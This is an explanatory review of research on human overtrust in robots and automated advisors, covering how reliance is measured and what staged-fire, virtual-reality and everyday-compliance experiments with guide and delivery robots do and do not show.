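# Human overtrust in robots and automated advisors: what experiments and field studies show, and whether honest signals of limits help

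## What is overtrust, and how does it differ from sensible reliance?

Overtrust is trust in a machine beyond what it can do, so that a person relies on it when they should not. The idea comes from automation research, which studies how pilots, ships' officers and plant operators work with machines that sense, decide or act for them. Researchers now also apply it to robots, cars, diagnostic software and chatbots. In an experiment at Georgia Tech, people in a staged building fire followed a guide robot, including some it had just guided badly.

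Accidents made overtrust an urgent subject before robots did. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the review from which most later work takes its definitions, begins with the pilots of an Airbus A320 who trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. It also cites the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. The review includes examples of the opposite failure too, such as paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

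### Trust, reliance and the match between them

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent", which may be a person or a machine, "will help achieve an individual's goals" when the individual is uncertain and vulnerable. Someone who already knows the answer or has nothing at stake doesn't need trust. Reliance is the act of following the machine's output, accepting it, or leaving it unchecked. Trust makes people more likely to rely on a machine but doesn't determine whether they do, and much confusion in the field comes from treating trust and reliance as the same.

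Trust is calibrated when it matches the machine's capability. On a graph with capability along the bottom and trust up the side, calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, overtrust above it and distrust below. A person can also be roughly right on average and still trust too coarsely. Their trust may hardly change between a machine that is right 60% of the time and one that is right 95% of the time. Or it may cover a whole system when only some functions deserve it, as when a driver who has learned that a car holds its lane well assumes that it will also brake for a stopped lorry. Calibrated trust therefore has to rise and fall with the machine's real reliability, both across machines and from case to case. (A machine's own statements of confidence can be calibrated or not, but that is a property of the machine, not of the person.)

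*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) gives names to the behaviours that overtrust and distrust tend to produce. Overtrust tends to lead to "misuse", which is overreliance on automation, and distrust to "disuse", which is neglecting or underusing it. False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and when faults are rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a fault occurs on one flight in 1,000, and an alarm detects every fault but also sounds on 1% of the flights without one. Over 1,000 flights it will sound about eleven times, and about ten of those alarms will be false. A crew that learns to ignore the alarm is right that it is usually false, but will eventually ignore a real fault. Parasuraman and Riley held designers and managers partly responsible, because they may automate a task with little thought for how people will perform around it. They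 called this "abuse" of automation and argued that it can promote both misuse and disuse.

### Automation bias and its two errors

Automation bias is a more specific idea than overtrust. It means using an automated cue as a substitute for seeking and weighing information oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which the cue is "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The definition distinguishes two errors that can follow.

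A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice despite available information that contradicts it. For example, a prescribing program wrongly warns that two drugs are dangerous together, and the doctor cancels the prescription even though the reference book on the desk lists the combination as safe. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not flag it. For example, the program gives no warning about a tenfold overdose, and the doctor, who would have noticed the dose on a paper form, approves it.

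To detect commission errors, researchers have to give people false advice and a way to recognize that it is false. To detect omission errors, they have to make the automation fail without warning, and they need a rough estimate of how many problems people would have missed without automation.

### Why following wrong advice does not prove overtrust

In most research on AI advice, appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. This describes the ideal outcome well, but it is an unfair test of whether a person behaved sensibly, because people have to decide before they know whether the advice is right. At most, they know how often the advisor has been right before and what they can observe at the time.

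If an advisor is right in 90 of 100 cases, a person who accepts all its advice scores 90. Each case has two possible answers, so rejecting the advice means choosing the other answer. A careful checker who consults an available gauge catches 6 of the 10 errors and scores 96. A suspicious checker catches the same 6 errors, but checking also leads them to reject 9 pieces of right advice, so they score 87.

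| | Right advice followed (of 90) | Wrong advice followed (of 10) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind follower | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| Careful checker | 90 | 4 | 96 |
| Suspicious checker | 81 | 4 | 87 |

The score is 90, plus the errors caught, minus the correct recommendations rejected, so checking raises the score only if the errors caught outnumber the correct recommendations rejected. In general, let *p* be the share of cases in which the advisor is right, *h* the share of its errors that the person catches, and *f* the share of its right advice that the person wrongly rejects. Checking beats blind following when (1 − *p*)*h* is greater than *pf*, or equivalently when *h*/*f* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). For this advisor the threshold is 9, and the suspicious checker, with *h* at 60% and *f* at 10%, has a ratio of only 6.

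The threshold rises steeply as machines improve. For an advisor that is right in 99 of 100 cases, it is 99, so a person who catches 60% of the errors benefits from overriding the machine only if they reject less than about 0.6% of the right advice. Someone who can't check the advice that accurately does best to follow the machine every time. They will then follow its wrong advice too, but this isn't overtrust.

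Whether reliance counts as overtrust depends on how much harm the errors do as well as how many there are, so the stakes can reverse the ranking. If accepting wrong advice does ten times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the blind follower loses 100 units, the careful checker 40 and the suspicious checker 49. Even the suspicious checker then does better than the blind follower.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out that the usual definition leads to a contradiction. In many experiments, people with an AI advisor do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they rely on the AI too little. Yet when researchers sort the mistakes by that definition, most of the loss comes from people accepting wrong advice, which counts as relying too much.

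They propose comparing the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They look only at cases where the person's own answer differs from the machine's, and count how often the person and the ideal decision-maker each take the machine's answer. A person who takes it more often than the ideal decision-maker over-relies, and one who takes it less often under-relies. Someone may also accept advice as often as they should but on the wrong occasions, because they cannot tell good advice from bad, and the framework treats this as a separate fault. If the careful checker above makes the best possible use of the gauge, then the suspicious checker, who rejects 15 recommendations when rejecting 6 would be enough, relies on the machine too little, even though they still accept four wrong answers.

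This is the better standard, though it is hard to apply. Researchers can compute it for a laboratory task with many trials and known odds, but they can hardly do so for a single decision in an emergency, where each participant chooses once and nobody can say what an ideal person would have believed.

The distinction also matters when choosing remedies. Alberdi and colleagues (2009), reviewing omission errors by people using computer support, argue that the term "over-reliance" can misdescribe why people err. Organisations that attribute every such error to excessive trust tend to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address all the causes.

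### What a study has to report

The example shows that the share of wrong advice people follow is not enough to judge whether their reliance is sensible. The careful checker and the suspicious checker each follow 40% of the wrong advice, so both look far better than the blind follower, who follows 100%, but the suspicious checker makes the most mistakes of the three. Researchers also have to report how often people follow right advice.

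Studies of overtrust also have to report how people do without help. Someone who scores 90 by blindly following a machine has gained 20 points if they would have scored 70 alone, but lost 7 if they would have scored 97. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment with such a baseline, in which 120 medical students prescribed for nine simulated patients, sometimes with correct software support, sometimes with incorrect support and sometimes with none. In the simpler scenarios, correct support cut omission errors by 38.3% compared with no support, and incorrect support raised them by 33.3%. Without the unsupported cases, the researchers could not have separated the errors the software caused from those the students would have made anyway.

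Even within a single case, a person who gives the machine's wrong answer may have been swayed by it or may have held that answer already. To tell these apart, researchers ask for an answer first, then show the advice and allow a revision. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this procedure in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. It lets researchers measure how often people who start out wrong switch to right advice, and how often people who start out right keep their answer when the advice is wrong. Its drawback is that it makes people think before they see the advice, whereas few drivers, for example, work out a route before they turn on the satnav.

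Simpler measures are common, but they show only how much a machine's advice influenced people, not whether it deserved to. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two of them. The "switch fraction" is how often people drop their first answer for the machine's. The "weight of advice" is how far they move towards the machine's answer. Someone who first guesses 100, hears the machine say 200 and settles on 150 has moved halfway, which is a weight of 0.5.

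Finally, readers need to know what contrary information people had, and whether they could see it and had time to use it. Without the gauge in the example, no one could do better than the blind follower. The more plainly the available evidence contradicts the machine, the stronger the case that a person who follows the machine trusts it too much.

### Why questionnaires and behaviour come apart

Trust is an attitude, which researchers can measure directly by asking people about it, while reliance is behaviour they have to observe. On the whole, people's trust ratings predict their reliance poorly. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, collected published correlations between people's trust ratings and their actual use of automation, or agreement with it. The weighted average was 0.15, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a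 perfect one, so differences in trust accounted for about 2% of the differences in behaviour. Individual results ran from −0.23 to 0.71, some from samples as small as six people. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, also looked at experiments that varied how reliable the automation was. Greater reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised use.

*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) reports a similar result. In the study, 17 active-duty aviators performed four simulated flight tasks at once, with automation that was 70% or 90% reliable. Neither their general readiness to trust technology nor their trust in this system predicted how much they used it, but a higher mental workload made them more likely to accept its prompts. With only 17 participants,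 the study could have missed a link between trust and use as weak as the one Patton found, but it would probably have detected a strong one.

Lee and See had already explained how such a gap can arise. Beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and circumstances then determine whether people act on that intention. An operator may trust the automation but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. An operator with too much to do by hand may rely on a system they distrust. People who doubt their own skill also have reason to accept advice from a mediocre source.

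Part of the gap between how much people say they trust a system and how they behave may come from poor questionnaires. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of research on AI systems that explain their outputs, notes that ratings and behaviour did not match in several studies, and that researchers often write their own trust questions, which nobody has validated. Even with better questionnaires, an experiment that records only what people did measures reliance. Inferring overtrust requires further evidence, such as the reasons participants give for what they did.

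### Experiments that tell people what to do

Demand characteristics can undermine that inference in the laboratory. These are features of an experiment from which participants infer what is expected of them, and they comply for that reason. A volunteer who meets a robot in a university building may reason that the researchers put it there for people to follow, and that no university would let a volunteer come to harm. They then follow the robot because they trust the experimenters. This behaviour looks the same as overtrust, but it would largely disappear in a real emergency with an unfamiliar machine.

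Many robot experiments also use the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a hidden person steers the robot while participants believe that it acts on its own. This lets researchers make the robot fail in the same way and at the same moment for everyone, which an autonomous robot would rarely do. Research on AI advice similarly uses scripted answers. Raees and Papangelis counted simulated systems in 7 of their 22 studies, and warn that such systems may not reproduce how a real AI or its users behave. Participants may also see through the pretence, and someone who suspects that a person is controlling the robot may follow it for that reason. Researchers can check by asking participants afterwards whether they believed the robot was acting on its own and the danger was real. This helps, but people who have just followed a robot into a dead end have some motive to say that they never took it seriously.

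## Do people follow a faulty robot in a fire?

In a staged fire at Georgia Tech, every participant who came out into the smoke followed the robot, although half of them had seen it lose its way a few minutes earlier (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016, *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*). This surprised the researchers, because in online simulations by some of the same team, about half of the participants had stopped relying on a robot after a single failure. Later experiments at Penn State and the University of California, Merced have helped clarify what the two results mean.

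### The staged fire

According to Georgia Tech's account of the study, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, researchers asked volunteers, most of them college students, to follow a brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. The volunteers did not know what the experiment was about. A hidden researcher steered the robot. In the main experiment, it guided half of the participants competently. For the other half, it went into the wrong room and circled twice before it found the right one.

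The volunteers completed a survey about robots and read a magazine article in the conference room with the door closed. Meanwhile, the researchers filled the hallway the volunteers had come through with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. Volunteers who opened the door saw the smoke and the robot, now lit with red LEDs and pointing with white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. They could go where it pointed or leave through the doorway they had used to enter, which had exit signs.

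All 26 participants who left the conference room and had to choose an exit took the robot's, 13 after good guidance and 13 after bad. Ubergizmo (2016), a technology news site, reported that 30 people took part. The researchers excluded two for unrelated reasons, and two more stayed in the room. If the two who stayed count as not following the robot, 26 of 28 followed it.

The sample was small, but the result is too lopsided to be due to chance. All 13 participants who saw the robot fail still followed it, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 75% to 100% for the share of similar people who would do the same. A more serious limit is that the participants were students on a campus, in a study run by their own university, and may defer more than office workers or hotel guests would.

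Another 16 volunteers took part in three follow-up studies, in which the robot's faults were harder to overlook.

| What the volunteers saw | What they did in the smoke |
|---|---|
| The robot guided them badly, and an experimenter said it had broken down | 5 of 5 followed it |
| The robot stopped on the way, an experimenter said it had broken down, and it was still standing there in the emergency, pointing to the back exit | 4 of 5 followed it |
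| The robot pointed into a dark room with furniture blocking the way in | 2 of 6 went in, 2 stayed beside the robot, 2 left the way they had come |

These groups are too small to give reliable rates. Five out of five is compatible with a true rate of just under 50%, and two out of six with anything from 4% to 78%. Still, the pattern suggests that the timing of the robot's errors mattered. Participants disregarded mistakes it had made before the alarm and an experimenter's remark that it was broken. According to Georgia Tech, they questioned its directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency. Even then, four of the six did not take the safe way out they already knew.

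### Were they wrong to follow it?

The main experiment is weaker evidence of overtrust than it appears, because the robot's exit may have been a good choice. The smoke was in the hallway that led back to the familiar door. The robot pointed somewhere else, and a robot labelled as an emergency guide might well have been programmed with the location of a back exit. People might also have turned away from the smoke without a robot there. The researchers didn't test a group that faced the smoke without a robot, so nobody knows how many would have.

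The robot's earlier mistakes were also limited evidence about the exit. They showed that it was bad at finding a conference room, which should lower anyone's confidence in its directions. But a participant could think much less of the robot than before and still judge its exit a better choice than a smoke-filled hallway. Guo and colleagues propose comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and by that standard these 13 people may not have over-relied at all. The experiment does establish that the robot's record made no difference to what people did. If their trust fell after the errors, as it would have if it tracked the robot's reliability, it did not fall far enough to change anyone's choice.

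The dark room avoids most of this difficulty because a blocked doorway into an unlit room is visibly a poor way out of a burning building. Two of the six people the robot directed there went in anyway. This is the study's strongest evidence of overtrust, though the sample is small.

Demand characteristics may also partly explain why participants followed the robot. The session had begun with an instruction to follow it, and nobody had withdrawn that instruction. The "broken robot" condition is some evidence against this explanation, because an experimenter had told participants the robot was broken and all five followed it anyway. But when they next saw the robot, it was lit up and signalling, so they may have concluded that someone had fixed it or that the breakdown had been part of the study.

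Finally, the experiment had no human guide for comparison, so it can't show that people defer to robots more than to other people. If a person in a hi-vis jacket had led volunteers to the wrong room and then pointed to the back exit, most of them might have gone there too. The researchers suggested that the robot had become an "authority figure" under time pressure, which could equally explain why people would follow a fire warden. Volunteers could still have overtrusted the robot, even if they would have overtrusted a person too.

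*Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) describes a later online simulation in which a robot directed participants one way while a crowd of animated figures went another. Participants were more likely to follow the robot if it gave an explanation.

### The online mazes

The researchers had expected a different result because of their earlier simulations, which they published in full a year later. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Participants had to find the exit of a virtual office building, which they saw in first person and moved through with the arrow keys. Before each of two rounds, they chose whether to have a robot guide them.

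The robot behaved in one of three ways. An efficient robot went straight to the exit in about 30 seconds. A circuitous robot explored many wrong routes and reached the exit in about 90 seconds. An incorrect robot led the participant to a corner with no exit in sight and stopped. The researchers then counted how many of the people who had used the robot in the first round chose it again for the second.

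The experiment had two versions. In one, 106 people played for a $1 bonus that began to shrink after 30 seconds and was gone after 90. In the other, 129 people read that the study was about how people evacuate buildings and that they should act as they would in a real emergency. They would "survive" only if they got out within 60 seconds, and a countdown ran in the middle of the screen.

| Experiment | Followed again after good guidance | Followed again after a failure |
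|---|---|---|
| Online maze, bonus | 25 of 30 (83%) | 42 of 60 (70%) |
| Online maze, emergency | 29 of 30 (97%) | 31 of 60 (52%) |
| Staged fire | 13 of 13 (100%) | 13 of 13 (100%) |

The online simulations and the staged fire produced different results, but the difference is smaller than some summaries imply. Roughly half of the participants in the emergency version of the simulation chose the failed robot again, as did a clear majority in the bonus version, although Georgia Tech said in its release that people in simulations "did not trust" a robot that had made mistakes. The main difference is that the robot's record affected the online participants' choices. In the emergency version, a failure cut repeat use by about 45 percentage points compared with good guidance, whereas in the staged fire it made no difference.

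In both versions, people were about as likely to return to a robot that had stopped in a corner as to one that had taken a long detour. In pilot studies, some participants followed a robot for more than 15 minutes while it searched everywhere except where the exit was. When another robot ran repeatedly into a wall, people did not understand that it had failed. The researchers dropped both robots from the main experiments and kept only those whose failure people could recognise quickly. More people would probably have returned to robots with subtler faults.

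Participants' comments also make it harder to interpret these figures as trust. Of the 42 people who went back to a failed robot in the bonus version, 20 did not say that they trusted it. Some thought it was better than no guide, and others were curious. In the emergency version, curiosity was again the most common reason for going back, given in 13 comments. People who follow a robot through a virtual maze to see what it will do next are relying on it, but they aren't overtrusting it.

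### Why the smoke and the screen gave different results

Robinette and colleagues attributed the gap between their two online versions to the type of risk, an explanation that is hard to reconcile with the staged fire. They argued that money was a weak motive, since only about half of the participants ranked it first and the rest named time or fun, and that people took more care when the stake was survival, even of a simulated character. In the survival version, 70% accepted the robot at the outset, compared with 85% in the bonus version, and many wrote that they did not want to put their lives in the hands of a machine. Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, developed this into a theory in which people weigh how much they could lose against how likely the robot is to let them down.

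On that account, a hallway full of real smoke should have made people even more careful, and more of them should have abandoned the robot, but none did. The theory could still hold if the smoke frightened people so much that they stopped weighing risks, which is close to the researchers' own suggestion about authority and time pressure. But the online emergency had time pressure too, with a clock in the middle of the screen. Or the staged fire may have felt less dangerous than the researchers hoped. Students who took the alarm for a drill, or for part of the study, would have had no reason to second-guess the robot. We can't tell from the results whether participants were too scared to think or not scared at all, and the two would call for very different remedies.

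The experiments also differed in ways unrelated to fear. Online participants had to say before each round whether they wanted the robot. They had also read in the instructions that about half of people survived without a robot and that people with a bad robot typically did not, so going alone was the obvious choice after a bad first round. In the staged fire, the robot was already there, pointing, and participants had to decide against following it without being asked.

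The consequences of the failure also differed. The online robot failed to find an exit against the clock, the same task it was about to repeat, and participants who did not get out in time "died". Almost all of them vowed to survive the second round. The robot in the building had only taken some students on a detour to a conference room. Participants had reason to hold the online failure more strongly against the robot, and this may explain much of the gap without smoke or stress as a factor.

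People in the virtual maze knew of no exit, while people in the real building had walked in through one, so if familiarity mattered much, more people should have refused to follow the robot in the building. In an early simulation by the same group, described in *Trust in Emergency Evacuation Robots*, Robinette and Howard had 15 male students escape repeatedly from a virtual shopping mall. Five of them followed the robot every time it appeared, but four said they lost trust in it when it passed a clearly marked exit to reach one further away. The robot in the staged fire also sent people away from a marked exit, yet all 26 followed it, perhaps because the smoke in the entrance hallway gave them reason to think the marked exit was no longer safe.

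Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. A decisive experiment would use the same layout, the same failure and the same way of choosing in a real building and on a screen. Robinette and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell which of their two settings better reflected how people behave in an actual emergency.

### An alarm that nobody expected

Participants in the staged fire may have suspected that the alarm was part of the study, so a better-disguised emergency might produce different behaviour. *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) describes a study at Penn State in which researchers set off a smoke alarm during what seemed to be an ordinary experiment with a robot. The robot then offered to lead participants to a distant, less familiar exit. Some participants faced the alarm alone and others in groups, and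 the researchers compared two designs for guiding people out. Evacuation took less time when several robots shared the task.

The researchers tested 112 people and reported that 95.28% of participants followed the robot. That percentage can't refer to all 112, because 95.28% of 112 is 106.7 people. The only group size up to 112 that gives 95.28% is 106, with 101 people following the robot and five not following it. The figure therefore appears to leave out six people. Even if all six had refused to follow the robot, the share would still be 90%.

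This is good evidence that people will accept a robot's guidance when an alarm surprises them, but not that they will follow a faulty robot. The researchers' summary mentions no earlier mistakes by the robot, and a distant exit is not necessarily a bad one. The people in groups also did not decide independently, since anyone who saw others follow the robot had a second reason to go. For research on overtrust, the study is mainly useful as a baseline. It shows that nearly everyone will normally follow a robot that offers a plausible way out and has given no cause for doubt, so the 13 people in Georgia Tech's staged fire who had a competent guide were not unusual in following it.

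Other robots have had far less success. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes a simulated evacuation by Boukas and colleagues in which about 12% of the evacuees followed the robot's guidance. At the time, Wagner knew of no other group that had tested a physical evacuation robot on people. The 12% figure is not directly comparable with results from a robot that meets someone at a door, since influencing part of a moving crowd is harder. But the low figure matters because so much of the other evidence comes from connected teams. Wagner took part in the staged fire, the online mazes and the Penn State alarm study, and helped design the virtual-reality set-up that UC Merced uses.

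### From real hallways to virtual ones

Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues (2022) explain in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* why it is difficult to stage emergencies in real buildings. If the emergency convinces people, they may panic and hurt themselves, and an ethics board may refuse permission. If it doesn't convince them, their behaviour is weak evidence of how people act in real fires. Virtual reality lets researchers surround participants with simulated flames without putting anyone at risk, but researchers have to show that people in a headset behave as they would in a real building.

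*Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2025) describes a virtual reality version of an evacuation study that had already been run with a physical robot. The researchers registered their plan in advance so that they could not choose their measures after seeing the data. In both settings, people followed a robot to a room and read an article until a fire alarm sounded. The robot then tried to lead them past nearby, familiar exits to a distant one they did not know. In virtual reality, people's exit choices, evacuation times and trust in the robot were all close to those in the physical building.

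This weakens one explanation for the difference between the staged fire and the online mazes, that people follow a robot only when it is physically in front of them. A virtual robot in a headset can evidently produce much the same behaviour, at least when it has made no mistakes. But participants in both the virtual and the staged alarm knew they had signed up for an experiment. If trust in the researchers makes people more likely to follow the robot, it could have raised both figures equally. Wagner argued in 2021 that researchers cannot assume people will behave in a real emergency as they do in a laboratory.

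### Towards the flames at UC Merced

In the staged fire and the Penn State study, the robot sent people to an exit that might have been safe. Researchers at UC Merced removed that ambiguity in a study published in *Computers in Human Behavior*, in which the robot led people towards visible danger. Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* (2026) reports that nearly three in five participants followed the robot, even after it had lost its way and admitted its mistakes.

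The method grew out of a virtual-reality set-up that Holbrook, Holman and colleagues described in 2023 in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*. In that version, participants first meet a physical robot in the laboratory. They then put on a headset and enter a virtual copy of the room, where a copy of the robot takes them on a tour of virtual campus buildings. They walk by sliding their feet in special shoes.

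Much of the tour is meant to address the objection that people follow the robot because they think the experiment requires it. In the first building, the robot tells participants that they can go anywhere, and follows them for two minutes while they explore. It explains that they can leave by any exit they see, then asks them to lead the way out through one of their choice. By the time the emergency starts, they have already walked out of a building without taking directions from the robot.

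In the second building, the robot makes two obvious navigation errors. In the shooter version, participants then hear gunshots and see a bystander killed. The robot asks them to follow it, gives poor advice about where to hide, and then tries to lead them to a distant exit near the gunman, although they have seen others escape through nearby exits. In the fire version that Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues described, smoke fills the corridors and bystanders collapse while the robot leads participants away from clearly marked exits.

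For the 2026 study, the researchers recruited about 300 students and added physical sensations. Hong (2026), reporting for the South Korean news site Insight, describes a device worn around the neck that gave off the smell of smoke, and a heater for the fire's warmth. The robot made two wrong turns and acknowledged them, then announced an emergency and told participants to follow it. Among participants whose robot stayed on, 59% walked past safe exits or hiding places towards the fire or the gunfire. The figure was 69% for a humanoid robot and 49% for a non-humanoid one. When the robot switched itself off instead, everyone fled or hid.

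The switched-off robot provides a comparison that the staged fire lacked. Nobody walked into danger without guidance, so the robot must have caused the 59% to do so. They were not confused about where safety lay, because the danger was visible and audible and a safe alternative was close by. This is therefore much better evidence of overtrust than the 26 out of 26 in the staged fire.

It also suggests that visible evidence restrains people. When the robot pointed to an unfamiliar but plausible exit, nearly everyone followed, both at Georgia Tech and at Penn State. When it led them towards flames or gunfire, about two in five refused, and in the small dark-room condition four of the six did not go in. This is only a likely reading, because the studies differ in many ways. But it fits the follow-up studies in the Georgia Tech building, where people held the robot's errors against it only if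 they could see them during the emergency.

The gap between the two kinds of robot is probably not due to chance either. If the students were split evenly among the three conditions, about 100 met each working robot, and the 20-point difference would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way. Students who liked robots more were also more likely to follow. Another study from the same laboratory suggests that people also obey robots more passively. According to UC Merced's *How I AI*, a profile of Holbrook's work, more than half of the participants in one simulation delayed leaving because the robot told them to stay.

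The weakest point is still the absence of real danger. The researchers took the behaviour of the group without a working robot as a sign that students took the emergency seriously. This is reasonable, but people also run from gunfire in video games they take seriously. They are also used to games in which the story continues only if they follow a character who tells them to. The practice in leaving by any exit should reduce this effect but is unlikely to remove it. Players may also walk towards virtual flames out of curiosity, just as some of the online participants followed a failed robot. All the participants were students, as in most of the earlier studies, and none had a human guide.

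In the published design, every working robot also made the two errors. No group had a robot that guided them faultlessly, so the 59% figure doesn't show whether the errors reduced following. It also doesn't show whether the robot's admissions helped, because no group saw the same errors without an admission.

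## Do people obey faulty robots when there is no emergency?

People who follow a faulty robot in a fire may do so more out of fear and haste than because of what they think of robots. A guest in a house or a student at a locked door has time to ask questions and refuse. Researchers have tested odd or risky requests from robots in such calm settings, as well as robots' advice about killing in a simulated war. People often complied, but most of these experiments can't show that they did so because they trusted the robot.

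### Orange juice on a plant

In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) introduced people to a home companion robot in a suburban house adapted for research. The robot worked properly for some participants, but for others it navigated badly and gave faulty replies. The robot then asked participants to do unusual things, such as throw away private letters or pour orange juice on a plant.

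In *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot*, Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues report that 27 of the 40 participants poured the juice. People who met the faulty robot rated it as less reliable and less trustworthy, but they complied about as often as the others. The experiment rules out a very large drop in compliance, but with only 40 people it could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points.

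What the robot asked people to do affected their compliance more than the robot's record did. Whether they could undo the action had a significant effect on their willingness to do it. Accounts of the privacy requests conflict. Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017), in *Piggybacking Robots*, write that no participant carried out a task that breached digital privacy. Salem and Dautenhahn (2015), in *Evaluating Trust and Safety in HRI*, write that participants did follow instructions that would breach privacy. Salem and Dautenhahn both worked on the experiment, so their account is safer to rely on.

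Salem and Dautenhahn also report that several participants said afterwards they had followed the robot "because it was an experiment". Some said they were so absorbed by the novelty that they would have done anything it asked, and a few described being in "autopilot mode". One said they expected a robot to always give the right answer.

Someone may therefore pour the juice for any of several reasons. They may trust the robot's competence and believe it has a good reason for the request. They may not want to be rude, or may be curious about what will happen next. They may assume that the researchers would not let them do real damage, or decide for themselves that a glass of juice won't hurt a plant much. Only the first of these can be overtrust in the robot. Trust in the researchers is a serious alternative explanation, because long before experiments with robots, psychologists found that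 ordinary volunteers would do apparently dangerous things in a laboratory, sure that competent scientists had made them safe.

The Hertfordshire result is evidence against the idea that people obeyed mainly because they thought the robot was competent. The faults lowered people's opinion of the robot, so if that opinion had driven compliance, compliance should have fallen too.

But faults do not always lower people's opinion of a robot. In *Effects of Faults, Experience, and Personality on Trust in a Robot Co-Worker*, Sarkar, Araiza-Illan and Eder (2017) had people build a plastic toy car with an industrial robot that failed to pick up parts, gave wrong instructions, did both, or made no mistakes. The errors had no significant effect on how competent or trustworthy people thought the robot was.

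### Presence, manners and a human coach

Bainbridge, Hart and Kim (2011), in *The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents*, found that people were more likely to comply with a robot's unexpected requests, including one to throw books into the trash, when it was in the room than when it appeared on a screen. If people complied because they thought the robot competent, its physical presence should make little difference. They may have been reluctant to refuse face to face. A simpler possible explanation is that people who received a strange request over video suspected they had misunderstood it.

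A robot's manners can also affect whether people believe it. The University of York's *1.2.1 Considering human/machine interactions* describes an experiment in which a robot interrupted 30 people at home-like tasks to warn them of hazards, such as another robot overheating while it charged. For half of them, the robot kept a suitable distance, faced them and spoke politely. For the rest, it came too close, approached from behind and spoke abruptly. The University of Hertfordshire's *Social credibility and safety of assistive home companions*, which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that people were more likely to accept the polite robot's assessment, even when it contradicted their own experience. People who met the rude robot said they checked whether it was right. Politeness and perceived competence are therefore hard to separate, since people seem to infer one from the other.

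None of this shows that people defer to robots more than they would to a person. Haring, Satterfield and colleagues (2021) compared the two directly in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, analysing results from 60 people who practised finding military vehicles in blurry radar images. When participants wanted to stop, a coach urged them to keep practising. The coach was a woman, a small humanoid robot or a modified Roomba. All three used the same script, either in the room or on live video.

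Participants obeyed the robots for up to 11 minutes, but complied less with them than with the human coach. A second study, in a population used to a strict chain of command, gave the same result. Physical presence had only a weak effect, unlike in the experiment with the books. The first study had ten people in each condition, so small differences between the robots would have been hard to detect.

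Evidence is mixed on whether people comply more with robots that seem authoritative. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) summarises one experiment in which people were more likely to comply with a robot that seemed to have more authority than the experimenter, and another in which they complied more with a robot that had no authority.

### A robot at a locked door

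The volunteers in these experiments all knew they were taking part in research. Booth and colleagues tested people who did not know. They put a small wheeled robot, controlled by a hidden operator, at the entrances of two Harvard student residences, where it asked passers-by to let it in. Signs at every entrance told residents not to let strangers follow them in, and less than a week earlier students had received an email about thieves who did this.

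The researchers ran 72 trials with 108 people, some alone and some in groups. In some trials the robot was already inside and asked to be let out. In others it carried a box of cookies for an invented delivery company, Robot Grub.

| The robot's request | Individuals who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| To leave the building | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| To enter, with no disguise | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
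| To enter, delivering cookies | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |

Most people who were alone refused the plain robot, so people were not generally ready to obey. The cookies changed that by giving the robot an obvious purpose. People who met the plain robot often said they could not tell what it was for, while almost everyone who met the one with cookies thought it was delivering them. Many people would probably hold a door for a human courier with equally little evidence. Booth and colleagues cite a US government report from around 1999 in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts.

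Booth and colleagues counted every successful entry as overtrust, even when people had other motives for letting the robot in. One woman did so solely to share the video on Snapchat, and many people asked the robot to repeat itself so they could film it. Groups often laughed and talked about how novel it was. Refusals may also have had little to do with security, since only four in ten individuals helped the robot leave, even though letting it out posed no obvious threat to the residence. The researchers concluded that people were as likely to help it enter as leave, but 26 individuals are too few to establish that the rates are equal.

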